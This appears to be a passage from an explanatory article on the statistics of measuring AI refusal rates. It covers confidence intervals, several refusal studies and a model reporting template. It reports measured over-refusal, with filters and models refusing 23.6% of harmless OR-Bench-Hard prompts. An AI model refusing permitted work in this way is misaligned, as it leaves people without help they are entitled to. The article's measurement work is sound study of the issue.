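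If the other companies' models refuse 15% of the time, the interval clustered by prompt puts the rate for Anthropic's models between 72% and 84%, and the interval clustered by model puts it between 50% and 93%. Both intervals support the conclusion that Anthropic's models refused these requests more often. The wider interval is probably still too narrow for general claims, because three of the four Anthropic models are successive versions of Opus and are unlikely to be independent.

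A smaller part of the study raises the same issue with simple counts. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and sent each one five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused all 75 times, and the paper gives a Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100%. That interval fits only one of three possible claims:

| Claim | What counts as one observation | 95% Wilson interval |
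|---|---|---|
| The average rate on these 15 prompts | 75 responses | 95.1% to 100% |
| The average rate on harmful prompts like these | 15 prompts | 79.6% to 100% |
| The rate on one of the prompts | 5 responses | 56.6% to 100% |

(The middle row assumes that repeated responses to a prompt always agree, which is the worst case.)

Even the five responses may not be independent evidence. A content filter, not the model, produced all of the Anthropic refusals on these 15 prompts. If the filter always gives the same result for the same text, the four repeat requests add no information.

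*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes three layers that can produce a refusal: a filter on the request, the model itself, and a filter on the finished response. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter caused almost three quarters of these refusals, which a combined rate of 23.6% would not show.

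RefusalBench is weakest on individual prompts. Weidener and colleagues calculated an interval for each combination of prompt and model by bootstrapping its five responses. This interval has zero width when all five labels agree, which is common in such a small sample. A Wilson interval, which they used elsewhere in the paper, would have avoided the problem.

The paper also defines its main measure, strict refusal, in two ways. In the methods section it covers direct refusals and non-responsive answers, while in the results it covers direct and indirect refusals. The overall rate is nearly the same either way (30.4% or 30.2%), but the choice could matter more for a single model or prompt.

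Other studies report less, but enough to calculate an interval. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genetic sequences, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 of 200 requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of 200. If the requests are a random sample of similar ones, the Wilson interval for Sonnet 5 is 40% to 54%, and the exact one-sided upper bound for Haiku 4.5 is 1.5%. Sonnet 5's 47% refusal rate is an average over different sequences, not the rate on any one of them.

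### How often papers report uncertainty

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences, the latest from 2024. They found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is widely repeated as "only 16% of some 400 benchmark papers use any statistics."

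The exact percentage is uncertain. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement across all the review questions was only moderate, with a chance-corrected score of 0.52. Still, only a large number of errors would change the conclusion that most of these papers reported no uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks also tested abilities rather than refusals.

One possible reason is inconvenience, which Chandrahas (2026) tries to reduce with *evalci*, a free Python library. It takes a table with one row per response and returns confidence intervals, tests of differences between models and power calculations. To demonstrate it, Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not statistically significant.

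For yes-or-no scores, the evalci library calculates Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and either works for a single prompt. It also has a clustered bootstrap for repeated samples of the same question, which a tester with 20 samples of one prompt might choose by mistake. The bootstrap resamples whole questions, so with only one question, every resample is the same and the interval shrinks to a point at the observed refusal rate of 15%.

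Chandrahas also cites Miller for the claim that repeated samples of one item can make the correct standard error more than three times larger. Miller's figure comes from DROP, where the related items are different questions about one passage, so it doesn't measure the effect of repeated samples of one prompt on the standard error.

### A report for 3 refusals in 20

A good report lets readers recalculate the interval and see what it covers. The model, settings and judge in this example are invented.

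| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 3 refusals in 20 samples, an observed rate of 15% |
| Interval | 5.2% to 36.0% (95% Wilson interval) |
| Partial answers | 2, which the labelling rule treats as compliance. Treating them as refusals gives 5 in 20, or 25% (11.2% to 46.9%) |
| Model | Model M, version of October 1, 2026, through the developer's own service |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no removal of unlikely tokens, no system prompt, limit of 4,000 tokens, a new conversation and a new seed for each sample |
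| Prompt | Full text in the appendix |
| Dates | December 2, 2026, 14:05 to 14:25 UTC |
| Source of the refusals | The model wrote all 3, and no filter blocked a request |
| Judge | Model J at temperature 0. On human-labelled responses from Model M, it recognised 95 of 100 refusals and 98 of 100 other responses. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate of 14% |
| Stopping rule | 20 samples, fixed in advance. No request failed, and the count includes every response |
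| Scope | This exact prompt and setup on this date, not other wordings or later versions |

Miller suggests reporting the standard error in brackets. The table gives an interval instead, because readers who saw "15% (8%)" would probably add and subtract two standard errors, which gives roughly the Wald interval.

With only 20 responses, a person could read all of them in about ten minutes and replace the judge's labels.

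A summary could report the result in two sentences: "Model M refused this prompt in 3 of 20 samples at temperature 1 (15%, 95% Wilson interval 5.2% to 36.0%). It refuses the prompt less than half the time, but the sample is too small to tell whether the rate is above 10%."

Because some prompts are too dangerous to publish, Weidener and colleagues published hashes of their 15 harmful prompts instead of the text. A hash is a short code calculated from a text's exact characters, so anyone who later obtains a prompt through an approved channel can recalculate its hash and confirm that the wording is the same.
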